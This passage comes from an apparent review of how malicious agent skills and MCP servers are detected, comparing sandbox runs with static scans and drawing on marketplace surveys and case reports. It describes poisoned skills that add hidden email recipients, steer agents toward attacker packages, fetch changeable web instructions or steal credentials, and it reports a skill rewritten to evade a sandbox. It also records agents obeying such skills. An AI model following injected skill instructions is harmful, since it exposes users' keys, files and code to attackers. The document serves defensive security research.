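Running Sonnet in Claude Code nearly doubled both the successful attacks and the refusals. In the plain setting, 42 attacks had either never started or left no sign, compared with none in Claude Code. Sonnet's low number of successful attacks in the plain setting was therefore partly because it never reached some of them. In *SkillHarm*, another benchmark of attacks through skills, many apparent failures also happen because the agent never engages with the poisoned file.

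A sandbox verdict therefore applies to the agent the tester used. If a tester had run all 91 malicious skills with Sonnet in the plain setting and rejected every skill whose attack succeeded or was refused, the tester would have removed 47 skills. Haiku carried out 72 of the attacks in Claude Code, so at least 25 of the skills that passed the test would have harmed a user with that setup. Repeating the test with Sonnet might catch some of them, but the safest choice is to test with the model and framework that will run the skill.

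Each row has only one outcome per task, so the counts contain some randomness. The plain result for Haiku is hard to use because 56 of its 91 outcomes were unclear. The researchers left their OpenClaw results out of their conclusions because the framework and the models worked together unreliably.

Agents refused some kinds of attack more often than others. They often noticed suspicious hidden content and instructions meant to override their own. They more often carried out attacks that changed the system's settings or connected a new service, because these steps look like normal setup. A tester who treats refusals as warnings will therefore get fewer warnings about these attacks. Refusals can also be false alarms. Sonnet refused 5 of the 50 benign tasks in the plain setting, though none in Claude Code.

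Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether a user's standing instructions affect an agent's security. They gave Sonnet in Claude Code a user profile describing an impatient programmer who approves destructive commands in advance and keeps every access key in one text file. Refusals fell from 56 to 52, which the researchers treat as direct evidence of an effect. This evidence is weak because a drop of four could easily be chance, and successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31.

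### Tests of MCP servers

An MCP server is easier to test in one respect. The tester can call its tools directly, so results do not vary with whether an agent decides to follow an instruction. However, the tester has to supply suitable inputs, and the server has to start.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system now called SandScope. It puts different canaries in environment variables, files and tool inputs, starts an MCP server, calls its tools, and searches the replies that a model would see. It mainly tests for carelessly written servers that an attacker could exploit to obtain a secret, not for malicious ones. A canary in a reply shows only that a secret would enter the model's context.

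The researchers tested SandScope on 30 small programs with known behaviour. It reported 16 of the 18 problems. Both programs it missed contact an attacker's server without showing any sign of it in their output. SandScope raised no false alarms on the 12 harmless programs, but with so few of them, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 26 per cent. In a separate test, it found canaries hidden in Base64 and three other simple disguises that an exact search would have missed.

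Real servers were much harder to run. The researchers chose 100 popular repositories and identified a server to test in 91, but they completed a basic scan of only 35. Nineteen servers failed to build, 31 failed to start properly, and 6 failed or ran out of time during calls. A static scan would not have had these difficulties. SandScope could still list tools from another 36 repositories by reading the source code of servers that would not run.

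Tan and colleagues then called more tools on the 35 servers that had worked. They got 33 to run again and found canaries in the replies of 12. A canary in a reply isn't always a vulnerability. One server's environment-inspection tool returned a planted secret, which could be dangerous, but another server only repeated a made-up input in an error message. SandScope avoids tools that write, delete or execute anything, so it doesn't test some of the most dangerous ones.

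In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) compare static and dynamic analysis on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Their tool, mcp-sec-audit, detected two by static analysis and all nine by running them with hostile inputs and recording system calls. Static analysis detected both Python servers but missed the seven that use JavaScript, which the tool's static analyzer cannot read. The experiment shows that sandbox testing does not depend on the programming language, but provides little evidence about how it compares with a scanner that can read the code.

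Huang and colleagues also tested no benign servers, so a tool that flagged everything would have matched their result of nine out of nine. Five of the nine servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages, which need not produce any unusual system call, to prompt injection. The identical scores suggest that the tool was reacting to activity that all five servers shared, and a harmless server might behave in the same way.

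### Harm that leaves no trace in system calls

Some attacks do their damage in the agent's answer. In one AgentTrap task, the user asks the agent to send a status email, and a template in the skill adds a hidden recipient. The agent makes the system calls needed to send an email, as the user requested. Other tasks involve advertising links in a recommendation or invented market data. A monitor that looks for stolen files or unfamiliar addresses would not detect these attacks. AgentTrap can detect them because its judges read the agent's messages and output files and compare them with the request.

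*Trust Me, Import This* describes an attack of this kind on programmers. The attacker writes a skill that makes a coding agent prefer a particular software package, which the attacker controls or plans to publish. The skill itself steals nothing. When the user asks for a program, the agent writes code that imports the package, and the harm comes later, when somebody installs the package. In a sandbox, the agent might just write an ordinary-looking file. If it does install the package, it connects to a public registry that programmers use every day.

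A sandbox might therefore miss such a skill, so the researchers tested this with SandyClaw, Permiso's commercial sandbox. According to Permiso's *Introducing SandyClaw*, the customer submits a skill, chooses a model and supplies a test prompt. SandyClaw then runs the skill with a live agent and checks the record of the run with four detection engines and Permiso's own rules. Permiso claims that "nothing the skill does goes unobserved" and rates SandyClaw's resistance to evasion as high, but it gives no recall or false-positive rate.

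The researchers submitted five skills, each optimised for a different open model, to SandyClaw and seven scanner setups. Among the three static setups, Cisco's scanner and SkillRisk found nothing, and SkillCheck from Repello AI rated the skills low risk. Of the four setups that used language models or agents, only Snyk's tool flagged the skills. SandyClaw classified all five as malicious.

This is better than the nature of the attack would suggest, but the sandbox run may not be the reason. SandyClaw also has a language model, in this case GPT-4.1, analyse the skill, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the result. Cisco's scanner missed the same skills with the same model, so the model alone does not guarantee detection. Detection also depends on the prompt and the information the model receives, and the experiment does not separate these from the effect of running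 the skill. The five skills also came from a single attack method, and the researchers submitted no benign skills, so the test does not measure how often SandyClaw raises false alarms.

The researchers then rewrote a flagged skill to evade detection, using the reasons SandyClaw had given for flagging it. SandyClaw's verdict fell from malicious to suspicious, and its report described the behaviour during the run as benign. Snyk's tool no longer reported any problem. The rewritten skill still made the agent use the attacker's package in 65.5 per cent of coding tasks. The test involved only one model and one package name, but it is evidence against Permiso's claim of high resistance to evasion, at least for this kind of attack.

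The behaviour is easy to trigger. If 65.5 per cent of tasks produce the package name, the probability that at least one of three independent tasks will produce it is 1 − 0.345³, or about 96 per cent. The behaviour is harder to recognise, because the tester sees only an import line with an unfamiliar name and has to work out that it matters.

A control run can help show whether the skill caused the agent's choice of package. The tester can also check whether the package exists, because recommending an unpublished package is a strong warning sign. But an attacker can publish a harmless version first and add the malicious code after the test. Many honest skills also recommend a package on purpose, sometimes one written by the skill's own author, so the tester still has to decide whether to trust the package and its maintainers.

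## Surveys of public marketplaces

In most of the experiments so far, a large share of the skills tested were malicious, but malicious skills are rare on public marketplaces. Several groups have tried to count them by scanning a marketplace, running the suspicious skills and reviewing the results by hand.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

The most detailed count comes from *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has also appeared as *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community registries that index skills stored in public GitHub repositories. They then narrowed the collection in three steps.

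| Stage | Skills | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the registries | 98,380 | – |
| Matched a suspicious pattern in a static scan | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Gave a runtime signal in the sandbox | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

Each candidate ran in a Docker container with 2 GB of memory, fake API and SSH keys, and a 60-second time limit. The programs tcpdump, strace and auditd recorded its network traffic, system calls and file changes. The sandbox did not forward outgoing traffic, which protected outside services but also prevented scripts from downloading a second program.

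The researchers activated skills in three ways: they called the entry points listed in each skill's documentation, gave the skill one typical, one unusual and one hostile input that GPT-5.2 wrote from its description, and repeated the run with different inputs.

The paper's description of the containers lists Python and Node.js but no agent. If there was no agent, the sandbox could test the bundled scripts but not whether a model would obey the text in SKILL.md files, which contained 532 (84 per cent) of the 632 harmful elements that the researchers later labelled. The verdicts on harmful instructions would then depend mainly on the reviewers' reading of the text.

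Two researchers reviewed a skill if it sent out a canary credential, contacted an undocumented address, decoded hidden code or unexpectedly sought administrator rights. Each independently compared the logs and code with the documentation and rated their confidence that the skill was malicious. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it at least probably was. About four in five runtime signals did not lead to confirmation, so a signal from this sandbox was a reason to review a skill but was not enough to show that it was malicious.

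### What the 99.6 per cent precision measures

The paper reports a precision of 99.6 per cent, which seems inconsistent with a review that rejected most of the runtime signals. The figure comes from a separate test on 150 malicious skills, drawn from the 157 the researchers had already confirmed, and 150 benign skills, drawn from the 94,093 that had matched no suspicious pattern. The procedure had therefore already correctly classified every skill in the test. The test excluded the difficult cases, such as the credential managers that the sandbox had flagged.

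The precision figure of 99.6 per cent is also inconsistent with the paper's error count. The researchers divided the 300 skills into five groups of 60 and report an average of 0.6 false positives per group, or three in total. If the procedure caught all 150 malicious skills, its precision was 150/153, or 98.0 per cent. A precision of 99.6 per cent would require 0.6 false positives in the whole test, so the researchers may have used the group average as the total.

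Liu and colleagues compare their 99.6 per cent with a precision of at most 1.1 per cent for Cisco's scanner. But the scanner's figure applies to the marketplace, where very few skills are malicious, while half of the skills were malicious in the test that produced the 99.6 per cent. Three false positives in 150 is a rate of 2 per cent, which would mean nearly 2,000 false alarms in a check of all 98,380 skills. The precision of that check would be about 7 per cent even if it caught all 157 malicious skills.

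The paper's examples of the scanner's mistakes are more useful than the comparison. The scanner treated a standard Python function for compiling search patterns as a sign of code injection, sample commands in documentation as exposed credentials, and a routine command for clearing a software cache as destructive.

The best outside evidence for the 157 verdicts is that the registries removed all of the skills after the researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues call this independent validation. The operators could see user reports and download logs that the researchers could not, but they were responding to an accusation, and a registry loses very little by removing a reported skill.

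### Dormant triggers and the count of 157

Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates to find out what the procedure had missed. They classified 93.2 per cent as dormant malware, with triggers that did not fire within 60 seconds. Another 4.9 per cent were legitimate security tools, and 1.9 per cent were attacks that needed more than one session.

If these percentages hold for all 4,130, the candidates include about 3,850 skills with dormant malware and 78 missed attacks. Adding the confirmed 157 would bring the total to about 4,085 malicious skills, which is 4.2 per cent of the collection and 26 times the published rate. Of the skills flagged by the static scan, 95 per cent would then be malicious, and the sandbox stage would have been largely unnecessary. The paper, however, justifies that stage by saying that static analysis cannot reliably tell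 malicious skills from benign ones.

The rest of the paper does not support such a high figure. It reports that most of the 605 skills that gave a runtime signal but failed the review were benign tools, and that a smaller number contained dormant or incomplete code. That means at least 303 benign tools, or 7.3 per cent of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, whereas only 4.9 per cent of the sample were legitimate tools. Chance could explain the gap only if almost every candidate that gave no runtime signal was malware.

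That is hard to believe, because the patterns in the static scan are broad. In the simplified form shown in the paper, one pattern matches any comment hidden in a page's markup. Another matches any line in which "always" or "must" comes before "run", so it would flag the many harmless skills that tell an agent to always run the tests.

The paper refers readers to an appendix for a breakdown of the unconfirmed skills, but that appendix only describes the containers. According to another appendix, the 4,130 include "an unknown number" of dormant threats, which contradicts the claim that about 93 per cent of them are dormant malware. The reviewers may have reached that figure by counting any code that runs only under certain conditions. Legitimate programs contain plenty of such code, for example a step that runs only on a company's live servers.

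Some skills in the confirmed set have dormant triggers. A skill called Stealth Ops downloads a second program only if it has administrator rights, the computer's name suggests a live server, and the time is outside working hours. Two other skills stay inactive until they receive a codeword through the framework's hooks. A 60-second test in a plain container would be unlikely to meet any of these conditions.

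The count of 157 is therefore best read as a minimum, assuming the reviewers' verdicts were right. Adding the 78 attacks that needed several sessions brings it to about 235, or 0.24 per cent of the collection. There is no good estimate of the maximum. Of the 94,093 unflagged skills, the researchers describe checking only those they considered for the benign half of their precision test, and they replaced 12 of these because they disagreed about them. Even if the final 150 were all benign, a sample of that size cannot rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that up to 2 per cent of the unflagged skills, or nearly 1,900, are malicious.

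### One publisher behind half of the cases

Of the 157 confirmed skills, 85 came from one publisher, and each of those impersonates a different brand. All 85 contain the same 26 lines promising that the user's credentials are never transmitted, and they also make the computer download and run a script from an outside server.

Without this publisher, 72 malicious skills remain, and the overall rate falls from 0.16 to 0.07 per cent. The identifiers in the paper indicate that the publisher was on skillsmp.com. Excluding its skills, the two registries have similar rates, at 0.07 per cent on skillsmp.com (51 of 73,193 skills) and 0.08 per cent on skills.rest (21 of 25,187). Another account publishing skills from a template could double the overall rate within weeks.

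Of the publisher's 85 skills, 83 both collect credentials and run a downloaded script, compared with 5 of the other 72. Static scanning is well suited to this kind of mass production because, after a sandbox test of one copy, a search for the shared text can find the rest without running them.

The other confirmed skills are more varied. One is a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three added lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script that uploads the user's files. Another tells the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of emails and not to mention it. Liu and colleagues sort most of the confirmed skills into 110 "data thieves", which run downloaded scripts, 16 "agent hijackers", which override the agent's instructions, and 8 that do both. The method may explain some of this imbalance, since a container without an agent would reveal the behaviour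 of scripts much more readily than the effect of instructions.

### A survey of leaked credentials

A month later, Chen and Zhang, with several of the same researchers, studied how often skills on the SkillsMP marketplace (skillsmp.com) expose credentials, whether through carelessness or malice. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from 170,226 current and historical ones. A keyword search, followed by an analysis of the surrounding text and code, narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates.

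This sandbox did contain an agent, Claude Code, which ran each skill for up to 120 seconds with fake keys in environment variables, settings files and any inputs that the skill's documentation described. Every fake key carried a label unique to that skill. The agent performed an ordinary task three times, then did three more runs in which a web page or other material it had to read contained a hidden instruction to reveal the key. A skill went to human reviewers if a leak appeared in at least two ordinary runs or at least one run with a hidden instruction.

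| | Liu and colleagues | Chen and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 98,380 | 17,022 |
| Candidates after static filtering | 4,287 | 3,156 |
| Candidates with a runtime signal | 762 | 1,427 |
| Confirmed malicious | 157 | 83 |
| Confirmed vulnerable but not malicious | Not counted | 437 |
| Malicious, as a share of all skills | 0.16% | 0.49% |
| Malicious, as a share of candidates | 3.7% | 2.6% |
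| Malicious, as a share of runtime signals | 21% | 5.8% |

Of the 1,427 skills with a runtime signal, three reviewers classified 907 as benign. These skills sent a credential during the ordinary runs, but their documentation declared the transfer and their task required it. The reviewers made this judgement because the sandbox could not distinguish an authorised login from a theft.

The study found five times as many careless skills as malicious ones. The distinction matters for judging a skill's author, but either kind can expose a user's key. The researchers also report that 76 per cent of the leaks required an analysis of both the instructions and the code. This analysis was needed more to confirm a leak than to suspect one. Only 111 of the 3,156 candidates had been flagged in both the text and the code, so at least 286 of the 397 leaks in this category were first flagged in only one.

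The paper reports that 466 of the 520 affected skills leak credentials at runtime, and that the other 54 contain keys in their source code that do not surface when the skill runs. This does not fit the paper's description of its method, according to which all 520 had passed a stage that required a runtime signal.

Chen and Zhang's rate of malicious skills is also about two and a half times the 0.19 per cent that Liu and colleagues found on the same marketplace. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since 83 cases in a sample of this size give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.60 per cent. The marketplace had more than doubled between the two snapshots, and the later snapshot included historical skills, some of which may no longer have been available. The later sandbox also ran for twice as long and had an agent that could follow instructions. The published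 data do not show how much each difference contributed.

Security companies have made larger counts. ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and classified around 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). The malicious share, about one skill in 300, falls between the two academic estimates. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) is part of a series based on 35,878 submitted skills. Such a collection is useful for finding new tricks but a poor basis for estimating how common malicious skills are, because people are more likely to submit a file that worries them.

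All these rates count skills, not installations. A user who installs only popular skills may face a much lower risk than one in 300, or a higher one if attackers manage to make their own skills popular.

### Surveys of MCP servers

Tan and colleagues found that many MCP servers do not start, which makes them harder to survey by running them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered 90,146 servers from public sources for *MCPZoo* and got more than ten thousand to run. In July 2026, *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger version of the collection, with 113,927 servers, of which 64,611 were distinct.

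The newer version uses several language-model agents to do the work of a human engineer. The agents infer what software a server needs, try to build the server, diagnose any failure, attempt a repair and try again. A server counts as runnable only if it responds to real requests through the protocol. More than 37,288 servers passed, which is 58 per cent of the distinct servers and 33 per cent of the whole collection, including duplicates.

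The researchers also ran existing security scanners on the collection. The scanners rated 96.89 per cent of the servers as risky, which gives a user almost no help in choosing between them. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also often disagreed.

Half or more of the servers may still have a real problem, because one server can receive several alerts. If a server has three alerts and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. "Risky" is a much wider category than "malicious", and includes servers that have security flaws but were not built to do harm.

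Language models that read source code produce many doubtful alerts too. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent based on Google's Gemini examined about 19,000 MCP servers and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model, meant to remove obvious errors, kept just over 15,000. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked a random 2,287 of these and accepted 438, or 19 per cent. Haiku may have rejected some real flaws, but the difference suggests that asking the same model again is a weak check on its first answer.

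Surveys that test running servers in depth are much smaller than static surveys, which run nothing. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes full dynamic tests of 414 publicly reachable MCP servers. Of the vulnerabilities found, 68 received entries in GitHub's public database of security advisories. The paper also cites a static survey of 67,057 registry entries, about 160 times as many.

Part of this difference comes from the time people spend checking results. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers, all chosen because they came packaged with everything needed to run. The automated analysis took an average of 675 seconds per server. Manual checking, which more machines would not have shortened, took another 568 seconds, including 379 spent verifying the results of the dynamic tests.

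### How many alarms would be true

These surveys supply the figure needed to estimate how a sandbox would perform on a real marketplace. An estimate could assume that SkillDetonate is run on all 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' collection, and that the 157 confirmed malicious skills are the only malicious ones. SkillDetonate had an average recall of 87.3 per cent on real malicious skills and an average false-positive rate of 2 per cent, and it took 153 seconds per skill.

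The sandbox would catch 0.873 × 157, or about 137, of the malicious skills. It would also wrongly flag 0.02 × 98,223, or about 1,964, of the benign ones. Only 137 of the 2,101 alarms, or 6.5 per cent, would be true. If the sandbox ran only the 4,287 candidates from the static scan, it would raise 83 false alarms, and 62 per cent of the alarms would be true.

| | All skills | Candidates only |
|---|---|---|
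| Skills run | 98,380 | 4,287 |
| Malicious share | 0.16% | 3.7% |
| True alarms | 137 | 137 |
| False alarms | 1,964 | 83 |
| Precision | 6.5% | 62% |
| Sandbox time | 174 machine-days | 7.6 machine-days |
| Model tokens | 1.4 billion | 60 million |
| Human review of alarms | 221 hours | 23 hours |

The sandbox times are for one machine testing one skill at a time, so 20 machines could run the whole collection in about nine days. The review times are based on the 379 seconds per server from *Parasites in the Toolchain*, and are only a rough guide because skills differ from MCP servers.

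The precision figures depend heavily on SkillDetonate's false-positive rate, which is the least certain input and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 10.5 per cent. As the rate rises across that range, precision would fall from 26 to 1.3 per cent on the whole marketplace and from 89 to 24 per cent on the candidates.

The calculation also uses the same false-positive rate in both columns, which probably overstates precision in the second. The static scan selects skills that read keys, contact servers or run downloaded code, and benign skills that do these things are the most likely to trigger false alarms in a sandbox. In Liu and colleagues' sandbox, 605 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates (14.6 per cent) gave a runtime signal. With that many false alarms and the same 137 true ones, precision would be 18 per cent instead of 62. SkillDetonate follows stricter rules and might do better,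 but nobody has tested it on these candidates.

The recall figure may not apply here either, because most of the malicious skills it was measured on used the same trick. If the candidates did include thousands of skills with dormant malware, the share of malicious skills would be far higher than the calculation assumes, but the sandbox would miss most of them unless it met the conditions that trigger the malware.

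### What scanning first saves and loses

Scanning first cuts sandbox time by 96 per cent in this example, removes most of the false alarms, and reduces how much hostile code is run. These are strong reasons to scan everything when checking a whole marketplace and run only what the scan selects, though a user with one skill to check gains much less.

The saving appears to lose no true alarms, with 137 in both columns of the table, because the table assumes that the 157 confirmed skills are the only malicious ones. Liu and colleagues looked for malicious skills only among the candidates, so their count does not show how many the static scan missed.

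The scanner from *SkillsMetric*, which is about as selective as the marketplace scan, caught 62 per cent of malicious skills and flagged about 5 per cent of benign ones. If the marketplace scan also caught 62 per cent, a rough estimate is that the collection contains about 253 malicious skills, 96 of which never became candidates. Running every skill would then catch about 221 malicious skills instead of 137. The 84 extra detections would take another 167 machine-days and produce about 1,880 more false alarms, or roughly two machine-days and 22 false alarms for each additional malicious skill. A marketplace with millions of users might well find that worthwhile.

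The loss would be greater if attackers adapted to the scan, for example by packing their skills. Scanners did so badly on packed skills in Ji and colleagues' experiments that using a scan as the first filter would keep most of these skills from reaching SkillDetonate, which can detect about 90 per cent of them.

Two reports suggest that real malicious skills get past scans. ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and another scanner after the campaigns of early 2026, but Unit 42 found five malicious skills there that the marketplace had not blocked. Zenity (2026), a security company, claims that it ran skills in a contained environment and found dozens of malicious ones that evade static detection. It announced this finding together with its own service for running skills. Neither report establishes what share of malicious skills the scans missed.

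A scan that only decides which skills to run should flag them on weaker evidence than one that gives the final verdict. Flagging a benign skill usually takes up 153 seconds of sandbox time, whereas a malicious skill that passes the scan gets no further check. Skill Vetter, an extreme example, caught 97.5 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged about half of the benign ones in one of Li and colleagues' tests. As a first filter for this marketplace, it would send about 48,800 skills to the sandbox. Running them would take 86 machine-days, and Skill Vetter's own scan would take another 25. If the two checks miss malicious skills independently, their combined recall would be about 85 per cent, almost as high as running every skill.

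A tester can also run a random sample of the skills that the scan did not flag. Running a thousand skills would take about 43 hours of sandbox time and produce around 20 false alarms. If the review confirmed no malicious skills in the sample, the tester could conclude with 95 per cent confidence, given a recall of 87.3 per cent, that at most about 0.34 per cent of the unflagged skills were malicious. In a collection of this size, there could still be about 320 malicious skills, twice as many as Liu and colleagues confirmed.

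## Reported attacks and the gap between checking and running

Surveys estimate how many skills are malicious, while reports of individual attacks show how an attack unfolds and when its harmful part becomes visible. These reports often give enough detail to work out what a scan and a sandbox run would have found on the day the configuration appeared. Few of them describe an actual sandbox run, so most of these results are reconstructions.

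### ClawHavoc

In early February 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) classified 341 as malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube downloaders, automatic updaters and similar tools. The attack worked as follows:

1. The skill's documentation has a "Prerequisites" section claiming that the skill needs another program.
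2. On Windows, the user downloads an archive and opens it with a password printed in the instructions. The password stops antivirus programs from looking inside.
3. On macOS, the user copies a command from a public site for sharing code and pastes it into a terminal. The command is encoded in Base64. It downloads a script, which downloads the final program.
4. The Windows program records keystrokes. The macOS program is Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

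A scan could have caught most of these skills, because the false setup step is in plain English, but the scanner would have had to interpret the meaning of that text. On similar skills in *MalSkillBench*, Cisco's scanner did well only with its language model switched on.

Running the skill in a Linux container would not have shown canary credentials being stolen, because Atomic Stealer cannot run on Linux. The log might still have shown the agent downloading a program from an untrusted source, which violates SkillDetonate's integrity policy. But the agent might instead have only told the user to do the setup step. According to Unit 42, the code-sharing site also let the attackers change the malware without altering the published skill, so the result could have depended on when the test was run.

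Two of the other malicious skills hid their attack in working code. They search a prediction market, but at about line 180 of the script, a single command downloads another script and runs it immediately. A simple pattern rule would flag that line. A sandbox run would reach it only if the test task made the agent search for a market, so a tester who only installed the skill would have seen nothing malicious. When Koi contacted the server, the server returned a command that gives the attacker interactive control of the computer.

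### A weather skill that either check would catch

Permiso found the weather skill get-weather-1.0.6 by having an OpenClaw agent scan the marketplace for threats. It links the skill to a publisher using the name rankaj. Koi published code from a weather tool listed under the same name. The code reads OpenClaw's .env file and posts the contents to webhook.site. The file's path and the outside address are readable in the script.

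If the script runs during an ordinary weather request, a sandbox test would catch it on the first attempt. But the path it tries to open uses OpenClaw's original name, ClawdBot. A tester who planted canaries only in a folder with the current name would find none in the outgoing traffic, although the log would record the script's attempt to open a missing file.

### A theft that one model refused

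Clawsights offers a leaderboard for Claude Code users. Its skill has the agent read the user's GitHub access token and send it to the leaderboard's website with a usage report. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) classifies this as credential theft. The site might use the token to confirm who the user is, but the token could also give access to private repositories, depending on its permissions. A scan can find the request because the skill's text contains the full command.

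The researchers redirected the skill's upload to a domain they controlled, then ran the skill in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the theft and refused. In later tests, Opus 4.7 consistently ran the same copy without flagging a problem. A canary test would therefore have recorded a theft with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

Datadog Security Labs also built a variant that uses Claude Code's feature for running commands before the model sees the skill's text. Opus refused to execute the skill, but the commands had already run. A tester relying on the agent's transcript would have counted this as a successful refusal, whereas a network log would have shown the upload. In a framework without that feature, the commands would not have run automatically.

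### The AIR demonstration

In June 2026, the security company AIR published an experiment with a skill that passed checks and later turned hostile. The skill, brand-landingpage, was described as a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

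The skill's files contain no harmful command. They direct the agent to install Stitch's software according to an online documentation page, to treat that page as the "ground truth", and to spare the user the details. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that an honest author would write much the same guide for new software. But AIR owned the page's address, which included the name Stitch.

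At first, the link led to Google's genuine documentation. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by the marketplace skills.sh. Once many users had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. A real attacker could later have restored the original page, as in the last row of the table.

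| Content of the linked page | Scan of the skill's files | Detonation |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine documentation | Clean | Clean |
| Instructions to run AIR's script | Clean, because the files are the same | Shows the agent downloading and running the script |
| Genuine documentation again | Clean | Clean |

A detonation on the day of publication would therefore have been clean too. Repeating it that day would not have helped, because the hostile instructions did not exist until AIR changed the page, so p in the earlier formula was 0 before then. The log would have shown a visit to the page, but agents normally read documentation when installing software. The best clue available to either method was the page's address, because checking who owned it could have revealed that the page was not Google's.

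Other people have confirmed the method but not its reach. Hoppe examined the submission, its review and the skill's file, which was still available in September 2026. The Hacker News reports that Trail of Bits, another security company, had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier. AIR is the only source for the claims that the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, that these included corporate accounts, and that AIR could have taken full control of every agent. It counted the agents from the addresses its script sent back and published the results while launching its own managed marketplace for skills.

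Attackers have used changeable outside content for profit. Unit 42 describes money-radar, a skill that advises on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. The skill requires the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any question, and to always use the list's referral links. The publisher can change the recommendations at any time. Running the skill in a sandbox would have recorded the request for the list, but no file theft.

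### Project files that ran code in Claude Code

A programmer can also receive a hostile configuration by downloading a repository. Researchers at the security company Check Point found three flaws in how Claude Code handled a project's own settings. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes what each flaw allowed and how Anthropic fixed it.

| Content of the project files | What happened | Fix |
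|---|---|---|
| A hook that runs at the start of a session | The command ran once the user trusted the folder, with no separate approval | A clearer warning (August 2025) |
| Settings that approve the project's MCP servers in advance | A server's start-up command ran before the user could read the trust prompt | No server starts before the user approves (September 2025) |
| A setting that redirects requests meant for Anthropic | Claude Code sent the user's API key to the attacker's server before the user answered the prompt | No requests before the user accepts (December 2025) |

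Anthropic fixed all three flaws before Check Point published the details in February 2026. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists version 1.0.111 as the fix for the MCP server flaw. The hook fix changed only the warning, so the command still runs if the user accepts the warning. The researchers demonstrated the flaws themselves and report no attacks on real users.

Similar flaws appeared later. In one, an attacker could disguise a repository as a folder the user had already trusted, and the repository's hooks then ran without a prompt. Intruder, which tracks software flaws, lists versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 as affected and 2.1.84 as fixed. In another, a project's settings file could select a permissive mode that skipped the prompt. The GitLab Advisory Database lists that flaw as fixed too.

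A scan could have found all three of Check Point's test cases, because the hook's command, the approval settings and the redirected address are readable in short settings files. The scanner would have to check those files as well as skills. A detonation would have to open the folder in a version of Claude Code that has the flaw. A clean run in a fixed version doesn't show that the repository is safe for someone using an older version.

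A simple search for canaries would also miss the API key theft. The stolen key is the one the agent uses to reach its model, so none of the fake secrets planted elsewhere would appear in the message. The tester would have to notice that the agent's requests were going to an unfamiliar address.

### How common such attacks are

Case reports cannot show how common these attacks are, because they cover only attacks that someone discovered and chose to publish. Companies that sell protection against them wrote most of the reports. The reports are also not all independent, since Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, now sells Koi's product.

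The reported numbers also measure different things. Koi's count of malicious skills on ClawHub rose from 341 to 824 by mid-February, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell from 12 to about 8 per cent. Both shares are far above the rates of under 1 per cent in the two academic surveys, which covered other marketplaces. Permiso instead counted 377 downloads for two malicious skills, but some people may have downloaded a skill without completing the harmful setup step.

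Counting these cases also cannot establish whether scanning or detonation works better, because Permiso found its weather skill by scanning and AIR designed its skill to pass scans.

### Marketplace scans and daily rescans

After the first reports, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. According to TechInformed, ClawHub first computes a content hash for each skill, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the files changes, and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If there is no match or no earlier AI analysis, ClawHub uploads the skill, and a language-model tool called Code Insight assesses what the code does. ClawHub approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. This procedure examines a skill's files but doesn't include running the skill with an agent.

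ClawHub repeats the scan every day, which can catch a skill whose author has changed its files, or an unchanged skill that the scanner previously missed. Rescanning cannot catch a change like AIR's, because the new instructions were on a web page and the skill's hash stayed the same. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* notes that the scans cannot reliably stop prompt injection, and quotes OpenClaw's founder calling them "one layer" of defence.

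The scans also missed some familiar attacks. Unit 42 found two skills from May 2026 with the same kind of false setup step as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. Another skill, omnicogg, had its malicious command at the start of a text file that was padded with 22 MB of filler, and many scanners skip files that large. It was still available in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had exposed it in March. Padding would help less against detonation, because an agent reading the file from the beginning would probably reach the command first.

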